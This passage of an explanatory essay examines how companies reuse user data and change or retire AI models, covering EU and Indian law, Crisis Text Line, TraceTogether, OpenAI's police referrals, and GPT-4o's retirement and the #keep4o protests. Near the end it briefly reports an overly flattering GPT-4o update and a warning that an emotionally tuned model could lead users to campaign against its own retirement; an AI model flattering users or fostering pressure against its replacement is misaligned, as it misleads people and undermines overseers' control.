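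The court also held that the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR isn't a legal ground in its own right. Meta had not relied on it, but some lawyers have treated it as a permission to train AI. On the court's reading, a company needs both a compatible purpose and a ground such as legitimate interest. Recital 50, however, says that a compatible use needs no separate ground, and the court acknowledged that legal writers disagree.

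The decision is final, but it covers only public posts. Meta announced at the same time that it would train on people's conversations with its AI, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW did not challenge that part. Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the reasoning important guidance for any company that wants to train AI on customers' data. A company that wanted to use support chats would still have a weaker case than Meta, because a person who writes to a help desk hasn't chosen to make the message public.

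### The proposed EU amendments

The European Commission wants to write this use of legitimate interest into the GDPR. Its proposal of 19 November 2025, recorded in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, would amend several EU data laws. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 88c would make clear that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems with personal data. Another clause would create an exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in training material.

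Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both. With a single written rule, companies would not have to rely on summary judgments such as the one in Cologne, which a court in another country might not follow. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. The proposal would let people object, but ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes that right as largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data.

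The member states have changed course on this during 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise draft of 15 April rejected Article 88c. On 21 October the member states agreed on a common position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) says this position would open personal data to AI training after all. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* adds that the position would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

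EU governments have agreed only on what to ask for in negotiations with the European Parliament, although noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) describes the change as "passed". Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The current GDPR applies until the two sides agree on a text. Even if Article 88c became law, a legal ground for training would not by itself make training compatible with a company's original purpose for collecting the data.

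### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general ground of legitimate interest. The Act covers consent in section 6 and "legitimate uses" in section 7, according to the contents of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). Section 7 is a closed list of uses that need no consent. One covers data a person has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, as long as the company keeps to that purpose and the person hasn't objected. The others concern state benefits and functions, legal duties and court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and employment.

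Neither AI training nor advertising is on the list. If the mother in the example lived in India, the company could use her message to answer her, but it would need her consent to train a general model on it. The company couldn't argue instead that its commercial interest outweighed her interests. So Indian law is closer than the GDPR to the view that a new purpose needs new permission.

The Indian Act is also more permissive than European law in one respect, because it doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. The posts in the Cologne case would largely have fallen outside it. European law protects those posts but lets a company weigh its interests against the user's. The Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, under the schedule the government published in November 2025, so Indian companies also have time to prepare.

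### Whether asking would bring improvement to a halt

Companies object that they change their products constantly and can't ask every user to approve every change. If users ignored the requests, a useful change would stall. If they pressed "yes" just to clear the screen, a real risk when requests come often, the company would have permission, but users would have no more control than before.

Supporters of this view reply that a company needs new permission only for material changes, meaning those important enough to affect a person's decision to use the product. In a year, the company behind the homework assistant could fix two hundred faults, replace the model twice and reword its hints every month, all without asking anyone about their data. It would have to ask before training a general model on the children's conversations, and again before selling a list of pupils who struggle with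 fractions.

The American rule narrows the duty further, because it applies only to data that a company already holds. Gateway could change its policy for information it collected afterwards, provided that it described its practices truthfully. A chatbot company could announce that it will train on conversations from 1 September onwards and leave older ones alone unless users opt in. This lets it improve its models, but it must keep track of which data it collected under which terms. Conversations that continue across the date are harder to handle, such as the old chats that Anthropic's 2025 terms covered once users resumed them.

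Deciding which changes are material is harder, and the Gateway order does not define the word. A company that would rather not ask for permission has a reason to call a change minor. One way to check is to describe the change to a few hundred users before launch and ask whether they would refuse it. If a company is afraid to ask because it expects most people to say no, that expectation is good evidence that the change matters to them.

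Low take-up is weaker evidence of objection, because many people who don't opt in have no objection and never answered. Under this view the company gets none of their data, so some improvements would come more slowly, or the company would have to pay people for their conversations. Defenders of the view accept these drawbacks because, they argue, the company is the one that wants the new use and can explain it better than its users can.

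Permission also means little if people lose the product by refusing. The Gateway order doesn't say whether a company may close the account of a customer who says no. But under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, making a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need counts against treating that consent as freely given. The homework assistant can coach a child without selling a list of struggling pupils, so a family that refuses the sale should be able to keep the coaching.

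## The view that some new uses need limits consent cannot lift

Consent protects people only when they are free to refuse, and it covers only the person who gives it. Some scholars therefore argue that certain new uses of a product or its data should be off limits even if users agree to them.

People have little freedom to refuse a service they badly need. A mother who can't afford a tutor will probably let the homework company sell details of her child's difficulties if refusing would mean losing the free assistant the week before exams. Her agreement shows only how much she needs the help, even though nobody has deceived her. For much the same reason, many countries don't hold workers to contracts that pay less than the minimum wage.

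The harm can also fall on people who never consented. If 10,000 families let the company train a model that predicts which children will fail at school, the company can run that model on any child whose homework it obtains, including children whose parents said no.

A company's promise also cannot bind the state. If the police get a court order for the assistant's records, the company has to hand them over, whatever it told parents.

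A fixed limit also stops people who would have agreed happily and lost nothing. The EU has accepted this drawback in a few cases. Its AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even if an employee agrees to their use. The only exceptions are for medical and safety uses. But anyone who proposes another such limit should show that asking people would not have worked.

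### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers answer text messages about depression, self-harm and suicide. It shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* describes Loris as a for-profit spin-off from the non-profit's founder, Nancy Lublin. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used the conversations to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in chats.

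People who texted Crisis Text Line had accepted terms that covered sharing their data. The Waltonian, a student newspaper, reported in *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data* that texters received a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure when they first sought help.

Politico described Crisis Text Line's data-sharing arrangement with Loris in late January 2022, and the non-profit ended it within days. On 31 January, it said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. danah boyd, a founding board member and former chair, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data.

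The organisation had a reasonable defence. Trujillo (2025), replying on its behalf in a medical journal, wrote that it had been open about its aims of spreading its methods for calming people down and perhaps earning money for its work. It made no money in the end. The data was also anonymised, though Silicon Republic pointed out that researchers have traced anonymised records back to individuals.

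A person in the middle of a crisis cannot properly weigh data terms. After the criticism, Crisis Text Line put a short bulleted summary at the top of its terms and promised to test better ways of asking for consent. A summary is easier to read than 50 paragraphs, but people still see it during a crisis. The service could instead have asked texters for consent weeks later and shared only the conversations of those who said yes, although a message about a past crisis could upset someone.

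The case is therefore a good reason for a rule against taking this kind of consent during a crisis. It supports a complete ban on commercial use only if such conversations should never be sold, and better consent forms can't settle that moral question.

The 2022 statement also didn't mention the software that Loris had already built. By contrast, the FTC's settlement with the photo app Everalbum required the company to delete its models as well as the data.

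### TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones running the app recorded which other phones came near them, and users who tested positive uploaded that record to the health ministry. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the government's digital programme, said the data was "purely for contact tracing".

On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. By then, nearly 80% of residents had the app or a wearable token that did the same job. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let the police demand information relevant to a case, and nothing exempted TraceTogether. The government amended the app's privacy statement the same day. Balakrishnan then admitted he had not thought of the code when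 he gave his assurance, and said the police had already used this power in a murder investigation.

On 2 February 2021 Parliament passed a law that limited use of the data to contact tracing, with an exception for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who used it for anything else could be fined up to S$20,000, jailed for up to two years, or both. The government shut the programme down in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records connected to one murder case.

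Better consent would not have helped here. Users had relied on a promise from a minister, Balakrishnan, and the police power overrode it without anyone deciding to break it. Only Parliament could restrict that power. The law it passed protected users less than he had promised, because it let the police use the data for seven kinds of crime, but unlike his promise, it was backed by penalties.

Chatbot companies face similar demands. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those 75 cases. Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, although the company had told users it would erase them within 30 days. The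 requirement lasted until September. A company can protect users from such orders most reliably by not keeping the data, but then a chatbot can't remember past conversations.

### Purpose limits for trained models

A company can also pass on a model trained on people's data without passing on the data. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want the law to restrict how the recipient may use the model. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), they imagine a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and anonymised medical records. To improve diagnosis, researchers use these to train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from a person's voice. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who phone its hotline.

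| Step | Whose data it involves | What the GDPR limits, on Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the recordings | Patients | The hospital must keep to its stated purpose until it anonymises the data |
| Storing or selling the model | Nobody identifiable, if training removed all personal details | Nothing |
| Running the model on a caller | The caller | The insurer needs a legal ground, but the hospital's purpose no longer matters |

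The caller could in theory refuse, but insurers can turn away applicants who won't consent. She also had no say in the training, because her voice was never in the data. The patients who volunteered made it possible to guess at her mental health, but none of them could consent for her. heise online's *Philosopher* reports that Mühlhoff made the same point in a talk, using the example of models from medical research that companies later use to judge job applicants.

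The gap in the law may be narrower than this suggests. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. If someone could extract patients' details from the hospital's model, the GDPR would apply to the model. But in a June 2025 talk, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff still said that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act covers the reuse of trained models.

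Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose allowing people to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. This would stop the hospital's model from becoming an insurer's tool. A matching rule for datasets would stop the insurer from buying the anonymised recordings and training its own model. Before training on any dataset, a company would have to find out and prove why it was first collected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say the danger of insurers acquiring such data is real, citing 2023 press reports that UK Biobank, a health research project, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

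Under their plan, a developer would also list the model's other possible uses, including unintended ones. If any were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model in a public database, and a regulator, perhaps the European Commission's AI Office, would check that later uses fitted the registered purpose. The developer would need the regulator's permission to release such a model for public download. The regulator could instead require the developer to keep the model on its own servers and admit only users whose purposes fit.

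The rule works well for the hospital, which collected its recordings for one stated reason, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot trained on billions of web pages written for countless reasons. On a strict reading, hardly anyone could lawfully train a general chatbot. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open whether a new purpose must match the old one or only be compatible with it, though they find the GDPR's compatibility test much too vague. They point instead to the lists in the proposed European Health Data Space, which allowed uses such as public health monitoring and banned others, such as decisions to exclude people from insurance. The EU adopted that law in 2025.

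Enforcement would be difficult too. The insurer could build the hospital's model into a larger one that produces only a risk score, so the predicted diagnosis would never appear in the insurer's records. A regulator would have to know where the larger model came from, so the plan depends on registering models before they circulate.

### When an updated system counts as a new one

The EU AI Act already attaches duties to a system's intended purpose, but it lets the provider define that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the purpose falls in certain sensitive areas, including education, policing and border control, the system usually counts as high-risk. The provider must then show through a conformity assessment, before releasing the system, that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

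A substantial modification is a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes a recital of the Act under which the changed system should count as a new one and be assessed again. Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't have this effect.

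A coaching assistant that families use at home is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Suppose schools begin to buy it, and the company advertises it as a way to decide which pupils join the advanced class. Its intended purpose has changed, and it is now high-risk. If the company later switches to a model that assesses pupils with dyslexia inaccurately, this could be a substantial modification even though the purpose is the same. But if the company sells tutoring firms a list of pupils who struggle with fractions, the Act's definitions may not cover this change, because they depend more on what a system is for than on whose interests it serves, and the assistant still does the same job.

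Ferrario asks when an updated system is still the same system. One of his examples is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease that mostly affects older people, its provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness rules to reduce differences between age groups, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers also modify it. Its accuracy stays stable and its provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree, and some have stopped trusting it.

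Under Ferrario's test, a system stays the same only if it keeps its basic technical function, the set of commitments by which people judge whether it works properly (such as accuracy and fairness), and its overall level of performance on those commitments. The new fairness rules and explanations changed the triage software's commitments, so it fails the test unless the provider had planned for such changes. Ferrario argues that the Act already works roughly this way, although it lacks a precise measure of overall performance.

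He suggests combining the commitments into one score with a few broad bands, so that only a fall into a lower band triggers reassessment. This would spare providers from repeating the process after every minor update. But the score could hide trade-offs, since a system might become less fair to older patients and more accurate for everyone else while staying in the same band. Regulators would need a minimum for each commitment as well as an overall score.

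The test would detect a new business model only if the provider had listed independence from advertisers among its commitments. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier raise a related objection to the Act, that a provider could avoid the high-risk category by stating a harmless purpose. They want a regulator to judge a system's purpose by how people could use it.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in a July 2026 amendment, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

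### Whether a general assistant has a purpose to drift from

Ferrario asks what ChatGPT is intended for, and suggests it could be answering questions, automating work, comforting someone on a bad day, or all of these. A limit based on purpose then seems either to forbid nothing or to stop the product from doing what people bought it for.

People made a similar objection to data protection law before chatbots existed. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that machine learning looks for patterns nobody anticipated, and that many big data enthusiasts wanted to abolish purpose limitation as outdated, but the GDPR kept it. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020), a submission to Canada's privacy regulator, considers the argument that designers can't identify every relevant purpose in advance. It argues that they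 should still choose the purposes they intend, and ask people for consent again when they want to add one.

That reply works less well for a general assistant, whose users find new purposes for it every day. If someone who subscribed for help with emails starts using it as a companion, the user has changed the purpose and the company owes no explanation. The company has changed the purpose if it redesigns the assistant to encourage companionship because lonely people stay subscribed longer. But because it sells the assistant as a general one, it can say that conversation was always one of the uses, and a purpose limit gives regulators little basis for disputing that.

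The objection is much weaker when applied to the data. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast has a narrow purpose, however many other things the chatbot can do. An employer who bought a prediction of her health based on that chat would be using the chat for a different purpose, which is clear even without defining the purpose of ChatGPT.

Lawmakers can also ban particular uses without listing all the permitted ones. Ferrario recommends that providers name the uses their systems are not meant for, and the AI Act can hold whoever repurposes a general system responsible. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. So a short list of forbidden uses can work even for a general assistant, but it won't catch a gradual change in what the assistant encourages people to do.

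### OpenAI's referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to a company post of 30 October cited in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). In these cases the company used people's private conversations against their wishes to protect someone else.

OpenAI had told users that this could happen, in increasingly specific terms:

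| Date | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the safety of users or the public |
| August 2025 | Human reviewers could report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others to the police; the company was not referring cases of self-harm |
| 28 April 2026 | It notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk" to others, even if a user hasn't spelled out the target, means and timing |
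| 30 October 2026 | It had made over 200 referrals in three months and would publish a safety report every six months |

The 2025 announcement came as the press was covering violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The practice was public by the third quarter of 2026, but someone who had confided in ChatGPT since 2023 would have had to infer it from a general clause in a privacy policy, and later from blog posts that most users had no reason to read.

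OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the April statement, describes how automated systems flag accounts or conversations and trained staff read them in context. The staff dismiss some cases, ban some users and pass a small number of cases on for deeper investigation, where mental health experts help with the difficult ones.

The case for referring users to the police rests on the people at risk, who never agreed to let someone plan their deaths in private. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that a Mother Jones investigation found the school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. By early September, OpenAI faced 30 new lawsuits over its alleged role in the massacre, she reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). Therapists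 also keep their patients' secrets, but in many American states they may or must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Letting users veto referrals would protect the people the police most need to hear about.

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that one worker felt she was reading people's diaries for a living, and describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the messages. Someone who has violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them may stop talking about them if a stranger could report the conversation.

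Mistakes are also likely when real plots are rare. Suppose ten in every million users are planning an attack, and the company's checks catch nine of them but wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the others. The police would hear about nine dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones. OpenAI's actual error rate could be much better or worse. Rijo notes that the company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, how many concerned specific people, or which countries' authorities received them.

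One referral shows what can be at stake for the user. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days. They released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators could not tell whether the man was developing a plan or going along with the chatbot's suggestions.

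Consent can't settle this case, because the user's refusal shouldn't decide whether the police warn a potential victim. That doesn't justify every referral a company might want to make. An imminent threat to someone's life is a strong reason to override a user's privacy, but a confession to an old theft is not. OpenAI's stated threshold is close to an imminent threat to life, but the company wrote it, describes it as flexible and can change it. By contrast, officials in Singapore would have had to go back to Parliament to use TraceTogether data for an eighth category of crime.

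## The view that users are owed the version they relied on

A company can harm some of its users by improving its product. Suppose the homework assistant's model solves 90 out of 100 typical problems, and the company replaces it with one that solves 95. The new model solves eight problems that the old one got wrong, but fails three that the old one got right. A child who mostly needs help with those three kinds of problem is worse off. A child with dyslexia who relied on the old model putting each step on its own line is also worse off if the new model writes in paragraphs.

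Under this view the company owes these children something, even though the assistant's purpose is still to coach them and the company has found no new use for their data. The claim is based on what users have put into the version they rely on. A developer writes software that expects replies in a certain form. A novelist spends months learning how to phrase requests so that the model matches her style. Other people confide in a model every night and come to know how it will respond. The company encouraged all this and earned money from it, but the users are the ones who have to start again.

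Companies can reply that people subscribed to a service, not to a version, and that the terms allowed for new models. Defenders of the view answer that a company invites people to rely on a particular model when it offers that model by name in a menu. They can add that the claim doesn't have to last for ever. It might amount to six months' warning, or the chance to keep paying for the old version. Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive gives companies a reason to keep the old version available, because consumers who can keep the unmodified service lose their right to cancel. But it doesn't require companies to do so.

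### What developers and chat users get

A pinned version protects developers from sudden changes only until the provider retires it, so its value depends on how much warning the provider gives.

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it shuts down most models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. It emails customers who are using the model, and their software can look up the shutdown date automatically. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice. *Model Deprecations*, which appears to be an older edition, promised six months and guaranteed that each model would stay available for at least a year after launch. Anthropic now instead publishes the earliest date it might retire each model, which is September 2027 for some current models.

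Cloud companies that host other firms' models can set their own dates for retiring them. Google gave customers six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, according to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

| Who uses the model | Warning before retirement |
|---|---|
| Developers, most OpenAI models | At least six months |
| Developers, specialised OpenAI models | At least three months |
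| Developers, OpenAI previews | Sometimes only two weeks |
| Developers, Anthropic models | At least 60 days |
| ChatGPT subscribers | 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5, 90 for o3 |

People who use a chatbot through an app generally can't pin a version, and OpenAI often adjusts a model's style without changing its name. It did this to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, to GPT-5.3 Instant in March and to GPT-5.5 Instant in May. OpenAI also warns that answers may differ when people continue an old conversation after its model is no longer available.

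How long people can keep using an older model depends partly on whether they pay and which product they use. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, subscribers could keep using GPT-5.3 for three more months, Quartz reported. Organisations can also turn on older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to leave its chat app's menu on 15 May 2026, but planned to keep it available to developers until at least 29 September.

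The difference has a practical reason. A developer's software may stop working when a model is withdrawn, while a chat user can still use the product. But chat users may also have built their working methods around a model, and they have fewer tools for testing whether those methods still work.

### When the chosen model is not the one that answers

A subscriber who keeps an old model may still get answers from another one. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced a router that could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before replying. It would do so "regardless of which model a person first selected", according to the announcement, which Wu (2026) quotes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during a chat if it turned to emotional topics.

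On 3 October OpenAI redirected these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to respond to distress as well as its reasoning model did. The change applied to sensitive parts of conversations when the user had selected a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. Suppose a widow selects GPT-4o and talks about her garden, then about her husband's death. GPT-4o may answer the first messages and GPT-5 Instant the later ones. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but she would have to suspect a switch before she thought to ask.

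OpenAI had a good reason to switch models, since a person in danger needs whichever model is best at recognising danger. But people who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional conversations lost it in those conversations. OpenAI could have answered much of that objection by showing a notice whenever the model changed.

Models with the same name can behave differently on different plans. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users and Go subscribers, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

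### Replika

Replika is an app in which each user talks to a single companion character. In February 2023 Luka, the company that runs it, removed erotic role-play, and characters that had acted as romantic partners began to turn users down. For people who used the app for romance, this changed its purpose as well as its behaviour.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School used the update as a natural experiment and found that users felt it had broken the continuity of their companion's identity. This feeling was associated with mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, summarise the Harvard findings on how close these relationships were. Users were more satisfied with their Replika than with most of their human relationships, including close friendships, and only close family ranked higher. About 37%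 described their Replika as a partner.

In March 2023 Luka restored erotic role-play for users who had joined before February, but not for newer users. The company therefore treated earlier reliance as a reason to make an exception, much as supporters of this view recommend.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research by Jaime Banks on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their character on another service. Others saw the character as inseparable from the app and grieved for it as they would for someone who had died. Because Soulmate sold companionship, its users' reactions are a poor guide to how people respond when a general assistant changes.

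### GPT-4o from default to retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu calculates that only the original model was the default for longer. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them they would have ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

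On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time and preferred its warmth, and that it had since improved the personality of newer models. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. If the percentage counts free users, it understates demand among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

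Fifteen days was hardly ample notice of GPT-4o's retirement. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, about nine weeks after the announcement.

Developers kept the older, pinned versions of GPT-4o, but these differed from the model chat users knew. OpenAI had offered the ChatGPT version to developers through an alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", and in March 2025 it said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated version. Wu found that it had never done so. The alias closed on 17 February 2026, after three months' notice, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the newest pinned version dated from November 2024. A chat user willing to learn the API could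 therefore use only an older version of the model they missed.

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI told developers that it would shut down the pinned versions too, on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that this was three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises in its own policy, and that the company gave no reason. The date still stood in early December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

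OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It costs less per token, but by default it reasons before it answers, which can slow replies, raise the total bill and break older software. Businesses that trained their own variants of GPT-4o will lose them on the same day. They can't rebuild them on a newer OpenAI model, because the company is closing self-service training to its remaining customers on 6 January.

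### What the protesters wanted

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business.

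Lai also found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights, consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share rose to 51.6% in the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". Expressions of grief and friendship did not become significantly more common. Lai concludes that the way OpenAI imposed the change helped turn private disappointment into protest, and that keeping a choice open can therefore matter as much as the quality of the new model.

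That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Complaining about losing a choice is already similar to claiming a right, so some overlap was likely whatever the cause. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, whose owners may have exaggerated their feelings for an audience.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and 42% wanted GPT-4o to stay or return. About 21% objected to routing, filters and other interventions in how the model behaved. Only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. These shares are provisional because Wu has not yet checked how accurately the model classified demands. Wu has checked only its classification of the reasons people gave, on a sample of 200 posts.

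If the figures hold up, many protesters wanted an explanation of the change rather than a permanent right to GPT-4o. Explaining a change costs a company much less than running an extra model. But neither analysis includes people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the switch, so they don't show how many ChatGPT users lost something they valued.

### Whether empathy had fallen

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot, each with ten user messages. Every model went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several measures.

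| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but two other differences were not: GPT-4o was worse at recognising danger, and GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice better left to a professional. These gaps were widest in particular conversations. When a 17-year-old described self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

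Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered the best ones, but they did not test this on users.

The study is weak evidence that the protesters were wrong. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The test ran all three models through the API, with a short system prompt and none of the history that a long-term user builds up. If the "GPT-4o" it used was one of the pinned versions, it was not the late version that people were mourning. Average empathy scores were near 9, which left little room for a warmer model to score noticeably higher. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet published a comparison of its scores with those of human clinicians. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and adjusted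 later models in response.

The findings about crises matter more for the decision to retire the model. They suggest that a version can feel better to its users and still be more dangerous for some of them.

### The case for retiring a model people love

A company that knows an old model misses signs of self-harm has a reason to stop offering it, even to people who have never been in danger. Sometimes the company can repair a model instead, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. But a repair also changes the behaviour people rely on, so a right to an unchanged version would preserve the model's faults as well as the qualities people like.

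Users' dependence on a model can be a second reason to retire it. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. This argument is too convenient for the company if every protest counts as a symptom of dependence. Some protesters were defending a way of working, and an adult may value a chatbot's company without being harmed by it. Even harmful dependence is a reason to end access gradually, because the people who depend most on a model are likely to suffer most if it disappears suddenly.

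Old models are also expensive to keep available. A provider needs enough machines to keep a model's weights ready for use however few people use it, so the cost per user rises as people leave. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces people who value a particular model to switch to another, and that researchers can no longer use the retired model for comparisons.

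These reasons don't all support the same decision. Cost is a reason to charge more, while a serious safety fault is a reason to withdraw a model first from teenagers or from emotional conversations. In most markets, OpenAI has introduced software that estimates whether a user is under 18, so it could restrict an old model to adults, although the estimates will sometimes be wrong. The case for immediate removal is weak for an adult novelist who uses GPT-4o for dialogue.

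### Notice, paid access and the weights

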